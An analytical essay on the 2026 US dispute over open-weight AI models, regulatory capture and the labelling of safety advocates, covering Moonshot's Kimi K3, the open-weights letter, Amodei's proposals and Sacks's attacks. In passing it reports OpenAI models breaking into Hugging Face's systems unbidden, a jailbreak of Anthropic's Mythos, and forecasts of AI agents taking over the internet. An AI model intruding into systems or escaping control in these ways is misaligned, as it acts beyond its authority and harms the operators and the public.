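Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model released in mid-July 2026, started the largest public argument about open weights so far. It was cheap and came close to the best American models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that some officials had already considered two measures against Chinese models in 2025. One would have put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations subject to licensing. The other would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped both plans. By July 2026 some of those colleagues, including Sriram Krishnan, had left, and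 the plans were gaining support again.

The Entity List probably would not have worked. Just Security, a law and policy journal, called it "puzzling" to apply export controls to what American companies obtain from abroad. Zhipu is on the list, but Hugging Face could still run its model.

On July 19, David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". Two days later Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, threatened sanctions over distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Officials suspected Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. That week OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. One anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought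 the administration a proposal to ban open models, but the published account doesn't name them.

On July 24, Nvidia and 24 other organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and Andreessen Horowitz, published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Techdirt credits Nvidia with organising it, but Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft shepherded it.

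The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede "real and distinct risks", including that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they point out that closed models can also fail, in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that when there are only a handful of closed models, each is a single point of failure. They add that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

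They never mention China, although the proposed restrictions targeted Chinese models, and they don't claim that limits on release are illegitimate. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", which implies that some later restriction might be justified, and they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They argue from consequences, so evidence about hacking can strengthen or weaken their case in a way it could not if they claimed a right to release weights.

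Many of the signatories had something to gain. None of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, and Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models. OpenAI and Google, which mostly sell access to closed models, did not sign at first but joined over the weekend. Signing was not a sharp break for OpenAI, which had already released an open model and whose spokesperson had said that week that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness". By September, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft.

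Anthropic was now the only leading American laboratory that had not signed. Its chief executive explained why on July 27 in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He opposed forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models, because the ban would apply to legitimate businesses, which are unlikely to include criminals or hostile armies. He wrote that such a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but that this "has never been my goal".

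He proposed three other measures:

- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China;
- cracking down on industrial-scale distillation;
- requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

Amodei agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control. He rejected what he took to be their view that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories state flatly that open models "broaden defensive capability" and let many researchers develop safeguards, but they never say that defenders must gain more than attackers. Amodei's counterexample from biology is strong. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. An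 open model that helps Hugging Face read its logs within hours would not give a hospital similar help against such a virus.

Two days later Mike Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, replied there in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). He thought Amodei opposed a ban in name while asking for measures that would stop good open models from appearing. His main example was distillation. He argued that if tests catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. He also warned that mandatory testing could become a box-ticking exercise that only the largest companies could afford. Anthropic, he said, often seemed to use alarm as marketing, which is part of a wider accusation that its safety warnings serve its business.

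Masnick's argument about distillation overlooks Amodei's main reason for the crackdown, which is to keep China's government from gaining more powerful AI than the United States. A test before public release does nothing about a model that a laboratory secretly gives to the army, so someone who shares Amodei's concern has reason to oppose distillation even apart from misuse by criminals. Masnick is still right that the measure would hurt Anthropic's cheapest rivals, and he doubted that Moonshot could have copied Fable 5, which had been available only briefly. The two sides disagreed less about distillation than they seemed to. The signatories also wanted legal remedies for "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", and the administration was distinguishing ordinary distillation from covert copying on a large scale, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

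His worry about testing is more convincing. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, but a small company that publishes a very capable one would still have to pay for testing. Astral Codex Ten estimated that testing would cost $25 million, which is trivial for OpenAI but could ruin a start-up.

Neither man discussed how the same safety test could affect open and closed models differently. Suppose that a law allows the release of a model only if it can't help a novice attack a power grid. A company selling access could pass by filtering requests, but a developer of open weights would have to pass without filters, since users can remove them. For models above some level of ability, the test could therefore permit closed release and forbid open release. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, says Anthropic's conditions amount to a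 ban, and for those models that might be accurate. Open-weight developers had raised a similar worry about SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, which would have imposed safety duties on the largest models whether or not their weights were public. But if a test stops a model because any downloader could use it to attack a power grid, the reason is the danger, and openness matters only because it removes the usual protection. Techniques like Moonshot's might let more open models pass. Amodei also mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable parts, which he thinks could make open weights safer.

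A better accelerationist objection to the test is that American law would not bind Moonshot. Amodei concedes that testing has to be global to be effective and hopes that China will cooperate against biological weapons. Until it does, a strict American rule would hold back American open models while equally capable Chinese ones remained available to download.

The White House sided with the signatories on open models in general. Its voluntary framework for examining frontier models, completed by early August, states that it does not restrict open models once developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The White House left the question of Chinese models for later.

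### National security divides the opponents of regulation

On November 20, 2026, two Republican House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had opened the investigation in April, before Kimi K3 appeared. The report compares the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, until Congress had to create a $5 billion programme to remove it. Models may be harder to remove, because users can modify and rename them and build them into other products. DoorDash estimated that replacing one such model could take six months.

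The chairs' 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, having companies record which AI components their products contain, and funding an American programme of open-weight models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). These limits on use are much milder than a ban on release.

But their reasoning is the kind accelerationists usually reject. The chairs argue that the government should act before the harm is plain, because with Huawei "the response came far too late". Safety advocates say much the same about dangerous models. Anyone who thinks AI companies should be free until harm is shown has to explain why a company should not be equally free to choose Qwen, especially since the committees accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data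 to China.

The Trump administration's opposition to safety legislation had hidden this disagreement. Sacks sees a duopoly of closed laboratories as the main threat and open models, including Chinese ones, as a remedy. Bessent and the national-security officials see a rival state gaining ground with stolen technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios in August that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed oligopoly than of Chinese competition. Outside the government, the Washington Examiner opinion article *China blows past America on AI* (2026) warned that Congress might restrict open models altogether and so stop American companies from catching up.

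The chairs are trying to satisfy both groups by proposing American open-weight models. Their proposal would give Airbnb and DoorDash an alternative to Qwen and reduce China's influence over American software. But it would do little about the cyberattacks the chairs describe. Criminals will not follow federal procurement rules, and they could strip the safeguards from a capable American model as cheaply as from Zhipu's.

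## The charge that safety concerns serve the companies that voice them

Masnick's claim that Anthropic uses alarm as marketing repeats a charge that accelerationists have made against safety advocates since 2023. They usually explain the charge with a theory about alcohol laws from the economist Bruce Yandle.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Yandle had worked on federal regulation in Washington, and in 1983 he tried to explain why so much of it cost more than it needed to. His example was laws that banned Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported them because they thought it wrong to sell drink on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day. A politician could take the bootleggers' money and repeat the Baptists' reasons. Yandle thought that rules with both kinds of support tend to last, even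 if the two groups never meet.

The theory also helps explain the form rules take. In 1977 Congress tightened the limits on sulphur from new coal-fired power stations. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, and mining interests in the eastern states, where much of the coal is high in sulphur, wanted to keep their customers. The resulting rules required new power stations to install scrubbers, which clean the exhaust, even if they burned low-sulphur coal from the West. A plain limit on emissions would have been cheaper but would not have protected the eastern mines.

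Andreessen applied the theory to AI in "Why AI Will Save the World", with Prohibition as his example instead of the Sunday laws. His Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers are executives who want regulation to keep out start-ups and open-source developers. A few weeks earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* (Confino, 2023) quotes Andreessen as saying on a podcast in July 2023 that big companies want "a government-protected cartel", in which nobody could enter the business without "fleets of lawyers". His firm's spokesperson declined to say which companies he meant.

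### Three claims in one charge

Someone who says that safety is a pretext may be making any of three claims:

1. The advocates do not believe their own warnings.
2. The rules they want would benefit large companies, whatever the advocates believe.
3. The warnings are false.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates are insincere | Private statements that contradict the public ones | Long-held views; costly sacrifices |
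| The rules benefit large companies | Costs that small rivals can't afford | Exemptions for small developers; large companies opposing the rules |
| The warnings are false | Very capable models that keep proving safe | Tests and accidents that reveal dangerous behaviour |

Rules can benefit a large company even if the warnings behind them are sincere and true. In the 1980s DuPont was the largest maker of CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. It resisted restrictions for years, then supported international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell more expensive substitutes. The limits probably helped DuPont against competitors that had no substitutes ready. But the ozone layer was thinning, and the chemists who gave the first warning in 1974 were sincere.

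A company's interest does reduce the weight that its warning deserves. The effect can be written in terms of odds:

odds of danger after a warning = odds before × P(warning if danger is real) ÷ P(warning if it is not)

Suppose someone puts the probability of a danger at 1%. A company that profits from alarm might warn of the danger in almost any case, say with probability 99% if it is real and 90% if it isn't. Its warning multiplies the odds by 1.1, which raises the probability to only 1.1%. A scientist with nothing to gain might be five times as likely to warn of the danger if it is real as if it isn't, and that warning would raise the probability to 4.8%. A company's self-interest is therefore a reason to ignore its warning, but not a reason to believe there is no danger.

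### The dispute between Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published a talk he had given in Berkeley. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that he called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and argued that AI companies should be open about what they are building and listen to people's concerns.

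Sacks, then still AI czar, answered on October 14 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated company shapes regulation for its own benefit. Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. His post combines the three claims, since "capture" is about who benefits and "fear-mongering" suggests that the fear is insincere, exaggerated or both.

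Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed SB 53, California's transparency law for AI developers, only because Congress had not produced the national standard he preferred. He compared the law to the labels on food and medicine, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Within days Sacks said the real issue was Anthropic's plan to bring in "Woke AI" through Democratic states. Amodei replied that studies had found no unusual political bias in Anthropic's models, and that the company had supported SB 53 only after the bill exempted all but the largest laboratories.

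The argument resumed in August 2026 on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that an Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks repeated the accusation of regulatory capture.

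In a post on X, Amodei did not deny that Anthropic has commercial interests but argued that its proposals go against them, because they slow the leading companies and leave smaller ones alone. He also compared fair institutions to courts, which can seem stuffy but protect vulnerable people better than a mob does. Sacks replied that any agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the office that licenses drivers in many American states and is notorious for its queues. He said new models would wait in line for approval while China accepted no such limits. According to Sacks, Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies see that power as a reason not to centralise it.

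Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its hygiene rules. He also repeats a joke by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that a sandwich shop there faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. The restaurants show that regulation need not end competition, but hygiene inspections are cheap. Drug approval is a less reassuring comparison, because trials cost so much that many small companies sell their discoveries to large ones.

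### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei (2026) asked the AI industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

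Amodei's plan would first place outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, inside each leading company, with much the same access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He noted that some kinds of agreement between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

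Sacks answered the same night. He told the companies to "go ahead", since they are the frontier, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). He also told them to stop claiming that antitrust law must be suspended "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process that would replace product liability (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). People who panic are usually sincere, so by then he was mainly claiming that the warnings were false.

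His challenge to the companies is a fair but demanding test of sincerity. If Anthropic slows down alone, a less careful competitor may take the lead and the danger may hardly change, so a company could fully believe its own warnings and still want the others to stop first.

Sacks also underrated the legal problem. He suggested that the companies agree not to build superintelligence, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. A June 2026 Lawfare article concluded that a coordinated pause might be the industry's most valuable safety measure and also the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

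But the companies may not need a new law. They can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which gives the department's view of whether the plan is legal. ProMarket recommends this for joint work on cyberdefence. A letter offers less protection than a waiver because a state or a private plaintiff could still sue. The companies could try it first, though.

### What the companies would gain

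Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their money from closed models, so they gain from any rule that open-weight developers would find harder to meet. ProMarket mentions critics who regard the security precautions around Anthropic's Mythos model as a marketing gimmick and a pretext for keeping it closed. But publicity about dangerous models can also lead the government to intervene. The export controls that took Mythos and Fable offline in June followed a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. According to Masnick, Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, alerted officials. Anthropic surely didn't plan to lose nearly three weeks of sales, so the episode is weak evidence about its motives, but it does show that advertising a model by raising alarm about it is risky.

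Compliance costs are better evidence for the charge. Kahn notes that Anthropic's sales were running at about $65 billion a year in August. If testing a leading model costs $25 million, as Astral Codex Ten estimated, the test would cost Anthropic 0.04% of its annual sales. It would cost a company with annual sales of $500 million 5%, and one with $50 million half.

A company also gains when the law makes its rivals do what it already does. This is Karpf's main complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He thinks Amodei is sincere, but that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he will revise them if they get in the company's way. Karpf also argues that the evaluators won't be independent if Anthropic's investors pay them well, and will end up applying for jobs at Anthropic if nobody does. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books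 before the energy company collapsed. He wants the government to enforce any rules.

Lobbying in the summer of 2026 fits this complaint. Palazzolo and Efrati's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* reports that the two companies worked together to make sure the administration's rules for frontier models would also apply to lagging competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI. That effort is hard to reconcile with Amodei's picture of a company that puts itself at a disadvantage. But neither competitor is small, and a safety rule that covered only two laboratories would not protect many people.

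Whether a slowdown would help Anthropic depends on its form, just as the form of the sulphur rules mattered to the eastern mines. Trent (2026) says in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the word "frontier" in Amodei's proposal "functions like a moat". That would be true if the rules limited every company to a fixed rate of improvement, because the leader would keep its lead. Amodei says he prefers limits that apply only to the very best models, which would let rivals catch up while Anthropic waited. His September plan could lead to either kind of limit.

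Some people who want more regulation have criticized the request for antitrust relief. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". Zephyr Teachout, a law professor known for her work against monopolies, goes further in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She objects to AI companies' requests for immunity from the laws against collusion, a regulator that deals only with AI, and federal preemption of state law. She thinks all three would free the companies from the law that binds everyone else.

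Teachout argues that liability gives companies a reason not to build certain products, because investors avoid those that could lead to ruinous lawsuits. If the leading companies could collude, she argues, they could shield one another from that pressure. Her argument doesn't depend on anyone lying. She thinks that exemption from the law could be worth trillions of dollars to investors, but also that many people in AI know very little law.

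Teachout's criticism fits the industry better than it fits Anthropic. Amodei opposed the 2025 attempt at federal preemption. In November 2026 he wrote that a federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The criticism of antitrust relief does apply to him, but it gives accelerationists little help because Teachout also wants stronger liability, more whistleblower lawsuits and new safety laws.

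### Evidence against the charge

Exemptions for small developers remove much of the problem with compliance costs. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Amodei says that the law exempts companies below that line completely, which is slightly exaggerated, because a smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations still has to publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents. He also says that Anthropic objected to the lower limit in SB 1047 and has asked for stricter tests of frontier models than of weaker ones. These choices would be strange for a company whose main aim was to keep start-ups out, though Anthropic gives up little by making them if the competitors it worries about are as large as Meta.

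The behaviour of other large companies is harder to reconcile with Andreessen's theory. If safety bills created a cartel, its future members should have welcomed them, but Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53, and OpenAI said only after the bill had passed that it could "live with it", according to The Decoder. Some companies may call for regulation in general to look responsible and then fight every actual bill, but they would then be using safety talk to avoid rules rather than to obtain them, as Andreessen's theory holds.

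Many of the warnings are also older than the companies. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that people had better be sure the purposes they gave machines were the ones they really wanted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had been working on the problem for a decade when OpenAI started in 2015. Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on accidents in AI systems in 2016, about five years before he helped to found Anthropic, as he recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Warnings this early are unlikely to have been invented to benefit companies that did not yet exist. However, they could still be wrong, and someone who sincerely believes them can start a company and come to prefer rules that suit it.

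Some people who warn about AI have little to gain from doing so. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, said AI systems might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell work at universities. Accelerationists answer that philanthropic grants give many researchers a different kind of stake. The scientists' sincerity also can't settle whether the warnings are true, because experts disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed the fear of extinction.

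Employees are a mixed case, because many own shares in the companies they worry about. More than 1,290 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter in July 2026 asking the government to help develop the means to slow AI down if necessary, according to Notebookcheck. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people who build these systems "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, agreed and put the probability above 10% within ten years. Trent treats such statements as part of Anthropic's marketing. But someone trying to promote Anthropic would have little reason to resign from it, and few companies would choose to market their products by saying they could kill everyone.

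### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic did a small part of what Sacks had told it to do. It postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

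The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much stronger response, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the six-week postponement would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research would continue. Keeping up the 14-day wait would have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

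Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait would delay it by only about four months, because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In his September essay, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two.

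A small effect on AI progress doesn't prove that the gesture was insincere. What matters for sincerity is how much Anthropic gave up. Suppose that the new model would have raised its sales by a tenth. At the August rate, a delay of six weeks would cost

$65 billion × 0.1 × 6/52 ≈ $750 million

The delay would be an expensive way to keep up appearances, but Anthropic can afford it and will lose less if it makes up the time later. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced the delay, so investors did not seem to expect much damage. Karpf had said in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public, and Anthropic went ahead with the sale that autumn. The delay is modest evidence that the company means what it says. It also strongly suggests that a company acting alone will not slow AI down very much.

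### The accusers' own interests

The accusers have interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups that would have to pay for compliance. Confino points out that he was an early investor in Facebook and was still on the board of Meta, its parent company, when he attacked big companies for wanting a cartel. Sacks came to the White House from venture capital. 404 Media accepts that AI companies can use fear to influence regulation, but finds the argument less compelling from Sacks and Elon Musk, who influenced regulation to their own benefit by working directly for the president.

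Critics who suspect that people call for AI regulation because they stand to profit from it could cite Musk's record. He signed the pause letter in March 2023, the same month he registered xAI. In October 2025 he sided with Sacks against Anthropic, and in September 2026 he responded favourably to Amodei's proposal to slow down.

Investors who oppose rules would likewise benefit from having none, whatever they believe, and the people who might suffer from an accident are mostly not their shareholders. The investors' sincerity is harder to judge, but one test is consistency, because someone who objects on principle to government control of AI models should object no matter who is president. Masnick accuses some investors of failing this test by claiming that the Biden administration wanted to shut down powerful models and then cheering when Trump's government put export controls on Anthropic's.

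If a financial interest were enough to refute an argument, Andreessen's case against regulation would fail along with Amodei's case for it. Both men could also be sincere, since people often come to believe what benefits them financially. Neither Anthropic's financial interests nor its accusers' investments affect whether the warnings are true. The attack on Hugging Face is relevant because it shows that capable models can do serious things that nobody asked them to do, though it doesn't show that they could kill everyone. Amodei gave a date for his fear about the internet, so by late 2027 it should be easier to say whether he was exaggerating.

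### A different complaint from AI ethics researchers

Some AI ethics researchers also object to talk of extinction, and accelerationists sometimes quote them as allies. When the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in 2023, Timnit Gebru and three colleagues, who had together written an influential paper on the dangers of language models, replied that the letter focused on imaginary risks and ignored real ones. The real risks they named were worker exploitation, the taking of data without permission and the concentration of power in a few companies.

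Their main complaint is that warnings about extinction distract from present harms. Even a sincere warning can draw attention away from a biased hiring program, so the complaint does not depend on anyone's motives. It could be right even if the danger of extinction were real but remote. It does require that people who hear about extinction care less about other harms, which researchers can test by experiment.

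404 Media observes that many critics of the industry would agree with Sacks that frightening talk makes AI companies seem more powerful and more valuable. But these critics draw the opposite conclusion about the law. Gebru and her co-authors asked for rules that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what their products do. xAI went to court to avoid a California law of that kind.

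## The words "doomer" and "decel" and the charge of a funded network

Most people who campaign for AI safety don't work for an AI company, so they can't be protecting its profits. Their opponents instead call them "doomers" or "decels," which suggests that they are hysterical or hostile to progress. Some accelerationists also call the safety movement a cult, say that a few rich donors pay for it, and blame its warnings for acts of violence.

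### How the labels spread

"Doomer" is older than the dispute about AI. According to iiab.live's *Doomer*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, internet users applied it to people fatalistic about problems such as overpopulation, peak oil and climate change. E/acc accounts on Twitter then applied it to people worried about AI, and added "decel", which rhymes with "incel". Andreessen used more formal language for investors in his October 2023 manifesto, which named "deceleration, de-growth, depopulation" as the enemy. Officials seem to prefer "doomer", perhaps because voters understand it without explanation.

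People used "doomer" loosely from the start. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* applied it to Tristan Harris, a former Google designer best known for criticising social media, after he co-wrote a newspaper article in March 2023 warning that AI's "godlike powers" would "master us". Beff Jezos also used it for OpenAI's directors, who were running a company that built frontier models. When they dismissed Altman in November 2023, he wrote that effective altruists and doomers had always planned to "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt", as Fortune reported.

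David Sacks brought the word "doomer" into government. On August 9, 2025, he said that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He was attacking the prediction that one frontier model would come to dominate all the others, and he pointed out that five American companies were competing vigorously. This was fair evidence against that prediction, but it had no bearing on whether developers should publish safety plans.

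In January 2026, Fortune (2026) described the "AI doomer mindset" as the view that unconstrained AI will be a net negative for humanity. That definition, which is Fortune's and not Sacks's, would include someone who worries only about unemployment. Fortune also reported that Sacks equated calls for better safety infrastructure with willingly giving up the race for AI dominance.

*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had already accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. His target was Anthropic, which had refused to assist with mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, two uses of AI that a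 person can oppose without believing that AI will kill everyone.

### Three people the label might fit

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a doomer by any definition. He thinks that if anyone builds superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone will most likely die, and he wants a worldwide ban.

Nathan Calvin is general counsel of Encode, a small non-profit that worked to pass SB 53, California's law on publishing AI safety plans. Supporting that law doesn't make someone a "doomer", because they could be concerned about fraud or cyberattacks. "Decel" fits even less well, because publishing a plan hardly delays a model.

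Dario Amodei is the hardest person to label. In 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, and he has since asked the industry to slow down, yet his company, Anthropic, builds some of the most capable models in the world. Officials treat the company as a home of doomers. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside its headquarters because it builds AI at all.

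| Possible meaning of "doomer" | Yudkowsky | Calvin | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks AI will probably kill everyone | Yes | Supporting SB 53 doesn't require it | No |
| Wants frontier development to stop | Yes | SB 53 doesn't stop it | No, but wants it slower |
| Wants legal safety duties for developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last meaning covers all three men, and it also covers many of their opponents. The Trump administration put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and the Republican chairs who investigated Chinese models want companies to record which AI components they use. A label this broad lets a speaker apply reasonable doubts about Yudkowsky's forecast to Calvin's transparency law, which doesn't depend on that forecast.

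### The cult charge

In December 2023 Techdirt published a review of the year by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*. It carried the joke credit "from the ai-doomerism-was-funded-by-a-cult dept". The review quotes the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who had admired effective altruism until it "became cultish". Pinker objected mainly to how the money was spent. He calculated that the half-billion dollars donors had spent on AI risk could have saved 100,000 people from malaria, at about $5,000 each.

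An effective altruist can accept that way of counting and still defend the grants. They would save as many lives on average if they lowered the chance of human extinction by

100,000 ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.000012

or about one chance in 82,000. Nobody can measure whether the grants achieved that, so Pinker may be right that malaria was the better investment. But that is a disagreement about probabilities, and it doesn't make the people on the other side a cult.

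Cults usually demand obedience to a leader and punish members who doubt. Effective altruism has no such leader, and in 2022 its main online forum offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of it. But the movement is socially narrow, and its members may well share blind spots. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which about 69% of members were men, 75% were white and 70% leaned left, with an average age of 32. They trusted Sam Bankman-Fried, one of their largest donors, until his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. He is serving 25 years for fraud. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* argues that the movement's advice to get rich in order to give the money away easily became an excuse for how the money was made.

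Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a blog about effective altruism, joked to Fortune that he would like to see a cult "saving 50,000 lives a year". The movement saves those lives through its work on health and poverty, but Pinker objected to its spending on AI.

### Who pays for AI safety

Sacks made the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" famous in a November 2025 post on X, which Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. It is unclear who coined the phrase. It is modelled on "military-industrial complex", which President Eisenhower popularised in 1961. Sacks had spoken months earlier of an "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex". TWiST Ticker, a newsletter for start-up investors, picked up the newer phrase in *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex* and applied it to three groups that were paying or working with online creators to warn about superintelligence.

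Sacks argued roughly as follows:

1. A few donors from effective altruism finance most of the groups that warn about AI.
2. Those groups have flooded the country with frightening claims.
3. That is why Americans distrust AI.

Good evidence supports the first step. Sacks relied on Weiss-Blatt, who mapped hundreds of organisations and traced much of their money to Dustin Moskovitz (co-founder of Facebook), Jaan Tallinn (co-founder of Skype), Vitalik Buterin (co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum) and Bankman-Fried. The largest source by far was Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Moskovitz funds with his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

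The headline figure of $1 billion needs to be treated with care. Weiss-Blatt first counted about $500 million since 2014, and a later summary reached $883 million. In a post copied in *Test Information Space*, she added $665 million held by the Future of Life Institute, which raised the two totals to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. That addition was essentially one gift of cryptocurrency from Buterin in 2021, and it makes up 57% of the lower total and 43% of the higher one. The institute had received this money, but much of it was still unspent. Her review of 2023 had credited Elon Musk with nearly 90% of the institute's funds, which can't be right if Buterin's gift is counted.

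Much of the rest paid for research. Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a laboratory that later investigated how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Some grants went to causes that a decel would not support. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* mentions $1 million for a magazine, The Argument, to cover "abundance, progress, and economic growth". The article's main subject is harder for the donors to defend. It is a scheme that places journalists in newsrooms, where they may cover the donors' favourite issue.

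### The policy fellowships

The grants that drew the most criticism paid for staff in Washington. In October 2023, Lazzaro (2023) described a Politico investigation that found Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. She called the funding covert influence by an organisation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

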